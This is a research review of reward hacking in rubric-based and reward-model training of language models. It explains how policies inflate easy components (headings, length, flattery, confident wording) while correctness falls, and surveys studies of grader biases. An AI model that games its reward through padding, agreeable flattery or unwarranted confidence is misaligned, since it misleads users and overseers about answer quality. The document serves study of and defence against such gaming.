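# Exploitation of Individual Components in Decomposed Reward Signals

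## What a decomposed reward is and what it means to exploit one component

A decomposed reward is a training score for a language model made up of separately scored parts, called components. One component might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether it is safe, and a formula combines them into a single number. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model, called the policy, writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that scored higher. Component exploitation happens when training raises one component, and the total with it, while the answer as a whole gets worse.

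### How a score trains a model

The number usually comes from one of two kinds of grader. One is a reward model, a network that reads an answer and outputs one number. Developers train it on pairs of answers until it can predict which of the two a person would prefer. The other is an ordinary language model acting as a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives the user's prompt, the answer and a numbered list of criteria, and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. With either grader, the number that the policy is optimized for is the training score. Many papers call it the proxy reward because it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly.

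A common way to train a model on scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely, so the best answer in a poor group is still reinforced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that an answer's standing is entirely relative to the other answers to that prompt.

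Best-of-n applies the same pressure without any training: the developer samples n answers and keeps the one that the grader scores highest.

Many training recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's word probabilities drift away from those of the starting model. Papers call this a KL penalty because they usually measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01 in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine, science, dialogue and writing, omitted it by default. The penalty limits how far the policy can move in any direction, good or bad. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that in their setting it had about the same effect on answer quality as stopping training early.

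### Why developers split "helpful" into parts

A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run code against tests, but it cannot check whether a reply about a medicine was helpful. Developers can instead train a reward model on human preferences. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that such models need many human comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features such as response length and formatting quirks. Splitting quality into stated criteria could avoid both problems. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that this approach also lets developers see why an answer scored high or low and decide which aspects of quality to reward.

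The usual form of the split is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging the answer to a given prompt. Each criterion is an item. The grader decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the grader marks the item as met and 0 if not. With positive weights, the result lies between 0 and 1, which makes scores comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

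Most items in a typical rubric are presence items, which reward an answer for including something. An absence item rewards an answer for avoiding a fault. Gunjal and colleagues phrase absence items positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and give them ordinary weights. Mahmoud and colleagues also allow items with negative weights that describe the fault itself, and an answer earns credit under their formula when the fault does not appear.

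Language models now write most rubrics, since writing thousands by hand would be slow. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 items per prompt, working from a reference answer, and label each item as Essential (weight 1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9). Their best variant beat a judge that simply rated answers from 1 to 10 by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In that variant, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating, so the reward was not a fixed weighted sum of item scores. Gunjal and colleagues describe such sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle.

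Not all decomposed rewards are checklists of this kind. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, scores several dimensions of an agent's behavior, including tool use, and takes a weighted average of the scores. Nearly all of the checks that produce those scores are deterministic programs. Other designs add a safety score or a length term to a reward model's output.

All of these are listed components, meaning a designer chose them and can read, reweight or delete them. A holistic reward model has no such list, but the people who compared answers for its training data may have favored longer replies or tidy bullet points, and the model can learn to score those features highly even though nobody asked for it. A policy can inflate both listed components and unlisted features like these. When something goes wrong, a developer can look up how much a "uses headings" item is worth,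 but has to run experiments to find out how much headings raise a reward model's score. An unlisted preference can also operate inside a listed component, because a judge working through a rubric may be more willing to mark an item as met when the answer is long and well formatted.

### An invented example

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take the painkiller ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. The correct answer is no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The rubric and both answers below are made up for illustration.

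| Item | Weight | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct answer | 4 | met | not met |
| Names the mechanism | 2 | not met | met |
| Lists warning signs | 2 | not met | met |
| Recommends professional advice | 1 | met | met |
| Uses headings | 1 | not met | met |
| **Score** | **10** | **0.5** | **0.6** |

The short answer is "No. Ask your pharmacist for an alternative." The long answer is that the combination is fine at ordinary doses, followed, under neat headings, by a note that both drugs affect clotting, a list of the symptoms of internal bleeding and a suggestion to talk to a doctor. The long answer scores a tenth of a point higher, although following it could put someone in hospital.

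GRPO would train the model on that 0.1 difference. If a group of four contains the two answers above, a bare "No" (0.4), and a second wrong answer with only the warning signs and the recommendation (0.3), the average reward is 0.45. The long wrong answer scores 0.15 above the average and the short correct answer only 0.05 above, so GRPO would reinforce the wrong one three times as strongly. The bare "No" is also correct, but it scores below the average, so GRPO would make it less likely.

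An answer that meets all five items scores 1.0 and would be a good answer, so the reward doesn't make a wrong answer the best one available. The problem arises when the policy can't reliably get the four-point item right but can easily satisfy the others. This difference in relative difficulty has its own formal theory.

### How to tell exploitation from improvement

A case counts as component exploitation only when the component and the training score both rise while an independent measure of the whole answer falls. This test is a narrower version of a general definition of reward hacking. Following earlier theoretical work, *RubricArmor* (2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when increasing an imperfect proxy reward decreases the true objective. The same test applies to an unlisted feature such as length, with the feature in place of the component.

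The third condition matters most, and "independent" can mean several things. A reference score comes from a stronger or separate grader that training never uses. If that grader applies the same rubric, it is independent of the training grader but not of the rubric's criteria, so it would confirm the 0.6 in the example above. Catching that case requires a measure that does not depend on the rubric. One option is a rubric-free judgment, in which a judge compares whole answers without seeing the criteria. Another is a separate set of expert-written criteria that the developer kept out of training.

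In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a good argument for trusting a reference grader when it disagrees with the training grader. They graded the same policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a reference, a stronger judge from another model family. Both scores rose at first, but later the training score kept climbing while the stronger judge's score fell. A stricter judge, or one with some other fixed bias, would shift its whole curve by a constant, which could not make the curve fall while the other rises. Divergence over time is therefore much stronger evidence than the size of the gap between two graders, which proves little. They concede that the argument does not cover a judge whose errors change as the policy changes. A single comparison at the end of training can also hide when real progress stopped.

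The reference is still a model in most of these studies. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models and call it a stronger reference, "not ground truth". When they checked the panel's members against medical and science experts, agreement was between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to spotting passes and spotting failures. Human graders agree with one another about as well on similar tasks, but this level of agreement still leaves plenty of room for error on any one item. Judging whole answers without a rubric can be even less reliable. In the science runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one rubric-free judge preferred the untrained model in about 1% of pairs and another in about 90%, which leaves the third condition undecided there. In medicine both judges preferred the untrained model, though by very different margins.

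### Where the fault can lie

The most obvious fault is a grader misapplying a rubric item. Suppose an answer to the ibuprofen question says "watch out for side effects" and the grader marks "lists warning signs" as met. This is over-crediting, where the training grader gives credit that stronger graders would not give. The rubric itself may be sound, and a better grader would fix the problem.

A rubric can also omit something that matters. The example contains no absence item for dangerous advice, so an answer that tells a patient a harmful combination is fine loses only the points for the missing correct answer. Even a perfect grader would score the long answer at 0.6. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate this fault from grader error. They compared the training grader with the panel on the same rubric to find over-crediting, then compared judges who saw the rubric with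 judges who did not to find what the rubric leaves out.

A rubric can also list every relevant criterion but weight them so that minor ones together outweigh a major one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every item has equal weight. An answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. The paper also describes a less visible problem, in which several items describe the same property in different words. An answer with that property earns points for each of those items, so the property carries more weight than any single number in the rubric suggests.

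Labeling items by importance does not prevent this. In Gunjal and colleagues' scheme, two Important items (1.4 together) outweigh one Essential item (1.0). *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring this weakness by failure score retention, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one core item. The ibuprofen rubric has a failure score retention of 0.6 if the correct answer is its only core item.

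In the example, raising the weight of the correct answer above 5 makes the short answer win. So does adding an absence item worth 3 points, "does not endorse a dangerous combination", which gives the short answer 8 out of 13 and the long one 6 out of 13. The same bad outcome can thus be seen as a weighting fault or an omission, depending on which repair one has in mind. Researchers disagree about real cases in the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues trace the loss of quality that remains under a strong grader to rubrics that leave important failures unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of a similar loss to adding up the item scores, since under any sum a policy can make up for a missed critical item with easy ones. In its medical runs, reweighting the items did not help, while requiring groups of the same items to be satisfied together recovered about a third of the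 loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further and sets the whole reward to zero when an answer fails an essential item, which would leave the long answer about ibuprofen with no reward.

### Why a longer answer proves nothing by itself

Policies trained on rubrics tend to write more, but a longer answer is not always a sign of exploitation. The seven-word answer about ibuprofen could improve a great deal by explaining why the two drugs clash and which signs of bleeding need urgent care. The extra text would raise several components and the training score, but it would also make the answer better for the reader. The third condition would therefore not be met, and there would be no exploitation.

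Longer answers can also accompany a real decline in quality without causing it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this in its medical runs, where the trained policy wrote four times as much as the untrained model. Its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then trained another policy with half the response limit. Its answers were 42% shorter but scored 27.1, hardly any better. In writing tasks, a policy trained on the same kind of summed rubric improved, and both rubric-free judges preferred it to the untrained model in nearly every pair.

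## Why optimization favors the component that is cheapest to raise

Economists have studied how paying for one part of a job can harm the rest of it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled an employer who hires a worker for several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not measure.

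### Effort goes where the pay is

In the main version of the model, the teacher's personal cost depends only on total effort:

$$C(t_{\text{basic}} + t_{\text{thinking}})$$

A teacher divides effort between basic skills and higher-order thinking, and past a certain point each extra hour is harder than the last. The teacher adds hours to a task until the pay for another hour no longer outweighs the added strain. Since an extra hour is equally hard on either task, the teacher will do both only if both pay the same per hour. A school that cannot measure higher-order thinking cannot pay for it, so with any bonus for test scores, the teacher will put all the effort into basic skills.

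The best contract may therefore contain no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed amount, even when the builder does not mind financial risk. The proof assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks.

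The best bonus for test scores is larger if teaching basic skills also makes higher-order thinking easier to teach. Rubric items can also differ in whether improving on one helps with the others. Rewarding a model for explaining how two drugs interact might help it reach the right answer about combining them, but rewarding headings probably would not.

The closest equivalents of effort in training are the limited length of an answer and the limited distance that a KL penalty lets the policy move from the starting model, though neither is exact because a language model does not get tired. The starting model also resembles the builder on a fixed fee, since it gives reasonable answers before anyone rewards it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers more broadly to people drafting contracts, since both can reward only what they can put into workable terms.

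### Leaving out something that people value

A reward can also omit part of what people want altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyzed this case with a robot that changes the world to raise its reward. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the reward covers only $J$ of them, with $J$ smaller than $L$. The argument rests on three main assumptions:

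- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the robot's reward rises with every attribute it covers, without ever leveling off.
- Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.
- The robot keeps improving its reward until it reaches the maximum, or indefinitely if there is none.

If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could sacrifice a little more of an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. The outcome may still be tolerable if those lowest values are not very bad. The main theorem gives conditions under which the robot eventually drives the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must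 be able to fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

A rubric fits these assumptions only partly, because its reward levels off. The score stops at 1, and an item that the answer already meets adds nothing more. A reward model's score, or a length bonus without a cap, fits better. The theory also shows that small gains in reward are gains in utility if the reward covers the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most utility and the robot wastes nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that people should keep revising the reward as the robot works.

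### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a more basic question: could raising the proxy reward ever lower the true reward? They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

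Here $J$ is a policy's average score. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy reward gives one point per room. The proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen (2 points against 1), although the kitchen is worth more to the owner (3 against 2.5). The ibuprofen rubric fails in the same way.

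For policies that choose their actions at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's average score is a weighted average over the things it might do, so shifting a little probability from one behavior to another changes the average for each reward by a proportional amount. Except in those two cases, some shift raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. This remains possible even among policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy. Language models sample their answers at random, so the result covers them to the extent that training could produce any mix of answers.

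By this standard almost every practical reward is hackable, and the label says little about any particular one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition asks whether a harmful change exists, and they make no assumption about which changes training would find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard too restrictive and proposes a test based on the outcome. The proxy must first be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. Hacking then occurs if optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes as:

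$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy on the left is the best one according to the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy.

### How much harm a drift penalty allows

Even with a KL penalty, a small scoring error can do a lot of damage. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a paper mainly about auditing repairs to reward models, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

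$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is its starting probability times the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty coefficient $\beta$, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model answers the ibuprofen question with the short correct answer (score 0.5) 99% of the time and the long wrong one (score 0.6) 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.02$, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{0.1/0.02} = e^5$, or about 148. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1.5 to 1, so the model now gives the wrong answer about 60% of the time. The average training score rises only from 0.501 to 0.56, while the share of correct answers falls from 99% to about 40%.

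| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Odds of the wrong answer multiply by | Final share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The first and last rows use the coefficients from *DeepSeekMath* and from Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, but they do not predict the results in either case, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group before applying them. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by that constant, so two graders that rank all answers identically can still produce different policies.

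The formula also gives the minimum KL drift needed to raise a component. If half of the starting model's answers already have headings, making all of them have headings takes at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 units of drift. For something that only one answer in a hundred contains, the minimum is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Raising a component therefore takes little drift when the starting model already does well on it fairly often.

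But the best policy does not depend only on which component is easiest to raise. Suppose the starting model also had a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer that meets all five items and scores 1.0. With $\beta = 0.02$, the formula would give that answer more than 99.9% of the final probability, but training has to find it first. With 16 answers per group, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in about one group in seven, while a one-in-a-million answer appears in about one group in 62,500. Learning from other prompts can improve those chances, but at first GRPO would have many opportunities to reinforce the long wrong answer and almost none to reinforce the excellent one.

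### How spread within a group sets a component's influence

GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so a component on which they all score the same has no effect on the update. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how a component's influence depends on its spread. They measure influence by the correlation between the component's score and the advantage, the normalized score that tells GRPO how strongly to reinforce an answer. For components that do not correlate with one another, and very large groups, it is:

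$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of component $i$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward. If two components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are about 0.2 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the component with the larger spread.

The score on a yes-or-no item has a standard deviation of $w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $w$ is the item's weight and $p$ is the fraction of answers that meet it. Suppose half of a model's answers to a hard medical question have headings and only 1% are correct. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the headings item, worth one point, and about 0.4 for the correctness item, worth four points. If the items are independent, headings have more influence on the update even though correctness has four times the weight.

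Ichihara and colleagues observed a severe case when they trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. With ordinary GRPO, readability rose and accuracy fell in all three. A Llama model eventually stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English sentences, one of which received a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an independent judge, preferred the trained Llama model to the untrained one in only 35.6% of comparisons, so that run counts as component exploitation. The judge preferred the other two trained models to their untrained versions in 53% and 66% of comparisons, despite their lower accuracy scores.

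The remedy is to normalize each component separately within the group before adding the results, which gives uncorrelated components equal influence. With this change, the Llama model won 68.8% of comparisons. However, a developer may not want equal influence. If each component is an item's weight times its score, the normalization cancels the weight, and headings count as much as the correct answer.

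Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalize components separately in *GDPO*, but apply the weights afterward. They point out that ordinary GRPO discards information. Suppose a group of two answers is scored on two yes-or-no components. If one answer earns 0 and the other earns 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better answer earns 2 by satisfying both components. Under GDPO, the gap between the advantages is twice as large in the second case as in the first.

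Normalizing each reward separately did not stop the policy from improving the easy component first. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word pieces). In the runs with their smallest model, both GRPO and GDPO earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered under both methods, but it recovered more under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

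With a larger model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The smaller reductions may have had little effect partly because, when all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight on length. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the weights made little difference under GDPO either. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in difficulty between the two components.

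Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. The untrained model solved 55.4% of the AIME problems. With the ordinary length reward, accuracy fell to 50.2% under GRPO and 53.1% under GDPO; with the conditional reward, it was 53.3% and 57.7%. The ordinary reward lowered accuracy only on AIME, where 85.6% of the untrained model's answers exceeded the length limit. With it, accuracy on the other four benchmarks rose under both methods. A developer who needs short answers might reasonably accept the lower AIME accuracy.

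### The rise and fall of the true score

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how such failures develop over training. They used reward models that give a single overall score, so their results do not show which feature of the answers was responsible. One fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and supplied the preferences for training proxy reward models. As they optimized policies against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their curve for reinforcement learning as:

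$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, so the best stopping point is at about 37% of the distance at which all the improvement is lost. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from optimization but peaked at about the same distance.

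The 2024 paper found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length cannot have been the only feature responsible.

### What the theory leaves open

A developer could predict which component will rise first by sampling answers from the starting model and measuring how often they meet each item. This prediction would soon go out of date, because once nearly every answer has headings, scores on that item barely vary and other items have more influence. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that training generally moves toward surface features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

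Predicting how soon quality will fall requires the constants in Gao and colleagues' curve, and estimating those requires a gold score, which real tasks do not have. The amount of preference data also matters, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied it without identifying an explicit law for its effect.

The theory also doesn't establish how large the loss will be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result of unlimited harm requires an attribute that can keep getting worse, but an answer to a single question can only be so bad. Skalse and colleagues count trivial and disastrous losses of true reward alike. They suggest ignoring losses below some threshold, and wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care.

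## What graders pay for when the content of an answer is held fixed

Researchers measure how much length, tone or layout adds to a grader's score by changing one of these features in an answer, leaving the rest alone, and having the grader score both versions. If "No. Ask your pharmacist for an alternative" scores higher with a heading above it, the grader is rewarding the heading.

A test like this identifies edits that a policy could exploit, but training may not lead the policy to exploit them. The policy would have to produce an edit on its own often enough for GRPO to reinforce it, and some other change might raise the score more. The tests also cover only the features that somebody thought to vary.

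### Why the comparison needs human votes

Some early evidence came from unedited answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as draws. When the lengths differed greatly, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer.

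That alone does not show a bias, since the longer blog post may have been the better one. Saito and colleagues therefore used a public set of conversations in which people had marked the answer they preferred. People also tended to prefer longer answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. On a measure of this gap, where zero means equal agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

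An earlier test by Zheng and colleagues, which Saito and colleagues describe, held the content fixed and padded lists by repeating their items. GPT-4 favored the padded answers less than 10% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so more than 90% of the time. A judge can thus reject crude repetition and still favor long answers more than people do.

### Five features, with people as the baseline

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, combined edited answers with human votes. They varied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. A language model that lengthens an answer may also change other things, so they had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to take it out again. They compared the two rewrites because both had passed through GPT-4o, so the difference between them was closer to the feature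 alone. Three people voted on each pair. The graders were four reward models trained on the same preference data and three language models acting as judges.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in only 33.7%. The votes on individual pairs were noisy. Judging by the published agreement rates, the three raters were unanimous in only about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority, less than the 25% expected if each had flipped a coin. The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable, because raters with no preference would rarely favor the longer version in only a third of about 90 pairs.

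Jargon produced a similar gap but would affect training differently. People preferred the jargon-heavy version in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%. The two disagreed on more than half of the pairs, but the reward models were close to neutral on average. Training on their scores would therefore do little to make a policy add technical terms everywhere or remove the ones that people dislike.

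The vagueness test did not hold the content fixed, since the vague versions mentioned many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. The reward models chose these versions in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Three of the researchers served as the raters because the questions needed expertise in language processing, and they were the most consistent raters in the study. The result matters for rubrics because an answer that mentions everything without explaining any of it could satisfy a long list of presence items.

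Lists were the exception. The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. A grader that rewards lists may therefore reflect what people want, although *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that training can easily amplify such preferences.

The effect of flattery depended on the kind of grader. The language-model judges chose the more agreeable version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, people chose it in about half, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. But reward models sometimes favored agreement when the user was wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a line to the prompt suggesting a wrong one. Across five reward models, the suggested answer then outranked the right one between 24% and 63% of the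 time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers was a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with those of a reward model. The researchers suspect that reward models turn small imbalances in the data into stronger preferences.

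They then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the losing answer was long, vague or full of jargon. The preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and the preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%. This shows that training data can change these preferences, but not that the original data caused them, since enough counterexamples might remove a preference of any origin.

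### Whether the preference for length has reversed

Fein and colleagues tested length on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, where a solution can be padded without changing its answer. For each problem, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) from a small Llama model. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Each percentage below is the share of problems on which the reward model scored a correct version, either original or lengthened, above the incorrect solution. The two correct versions were never compared directly.

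| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

With solutions of similar length, DeBERTa did no better than chance. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions came from the extra 300 words. The four newer models distinguished correct from incorrect solutions fairly well, but all of them did worse when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating training data to remove the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected for it.

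Another possible explanation is that the newer reward models penalized mistakes the small Llama model made when it padded the solutions, but a further experiment makes this less likely. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between a reward model's internal activations on verbose and on concise solutions, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions dropped to 46.6%, so its earlier accuracy had depended entirely on length. Three of the newer models regained 71% to 77% of the accuracy they had lost, though Skywork-Llama-8B regained little. The removed direction may also have captured other traits of the padded style, since the same model wrote all the long versions.

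The bias has therefore reversed on padded mathematics, but not in general. On RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, all four newer models still gave longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. This comparison did not hold content fixed, so some of the longer answers probably deserved their scores.

Benchmark-wide correlations also pool answers to different prompts, whereas GRPO and best-of-n compare answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 512 everyday prompts, the absolute within-prompt correlation between length and reward averaged only 0.10 across the five models. For these graders, pressure toward longer answers during training may be much weaker than the benchmark figures suggest.

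The reward models that preferred longer answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test were trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data and judged answers to everyday questions instead of mathematics. Either difference could explain why the two studies disagree. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer when one was a longer paraphrase of the other. Most were nearly neutral or favored the shorter version. A developer would have to test a grader on the task it will be used for to know whether length raises or lowers its scores.

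### Hedged and confident wording

Graders also respond to how certain an answer sounds. Fein and colleagues took right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of them. They argue that a sound reward model that can answer the question should rank the four versions as follows:

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

Here $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $U$ is an added expression of uncertainty. A correct answer without $U$ should score highest, and an incorrect answer should score higher when it expresses uncertainty than when it doesn't.

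The reward models mostly reversed the second half of this order, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged ones. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time, scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct one on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions. On the same questions, it scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models and four sets of questions. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on one set, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher than the direct one in 62.6% of cases.

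Some of this preference for direct answers is reasonable, since needless doubt makes a correct answer less useful to the reader. If that were the reason, a reward model should penalize hedging less on questions it cannot answer. Skywork-Llama-8B showed almost no such difference on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. It scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one in 99.7% of cases when it had ranked the answers correctly and in 98.6% when it had not.

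A statement of confidence alone can also raise the score. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared copies of the same answer that differed only in an appended confidence rating. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to copies with higher confidence ratings, whether people had originally chosen the answer or rejected it. A policy could therefore raise its score by claiming to be sure, without changing the answer.

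*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all five language-model judges changed some verdicts when answers contained markers of certainty or doubt. In instruction-following tasks, they preferred neutral wording to emphatic wording. The more capable judges were less affected. Graders may reward the absence of doubt more than emphasis, although these experiments used different kinds of graders and tasks.

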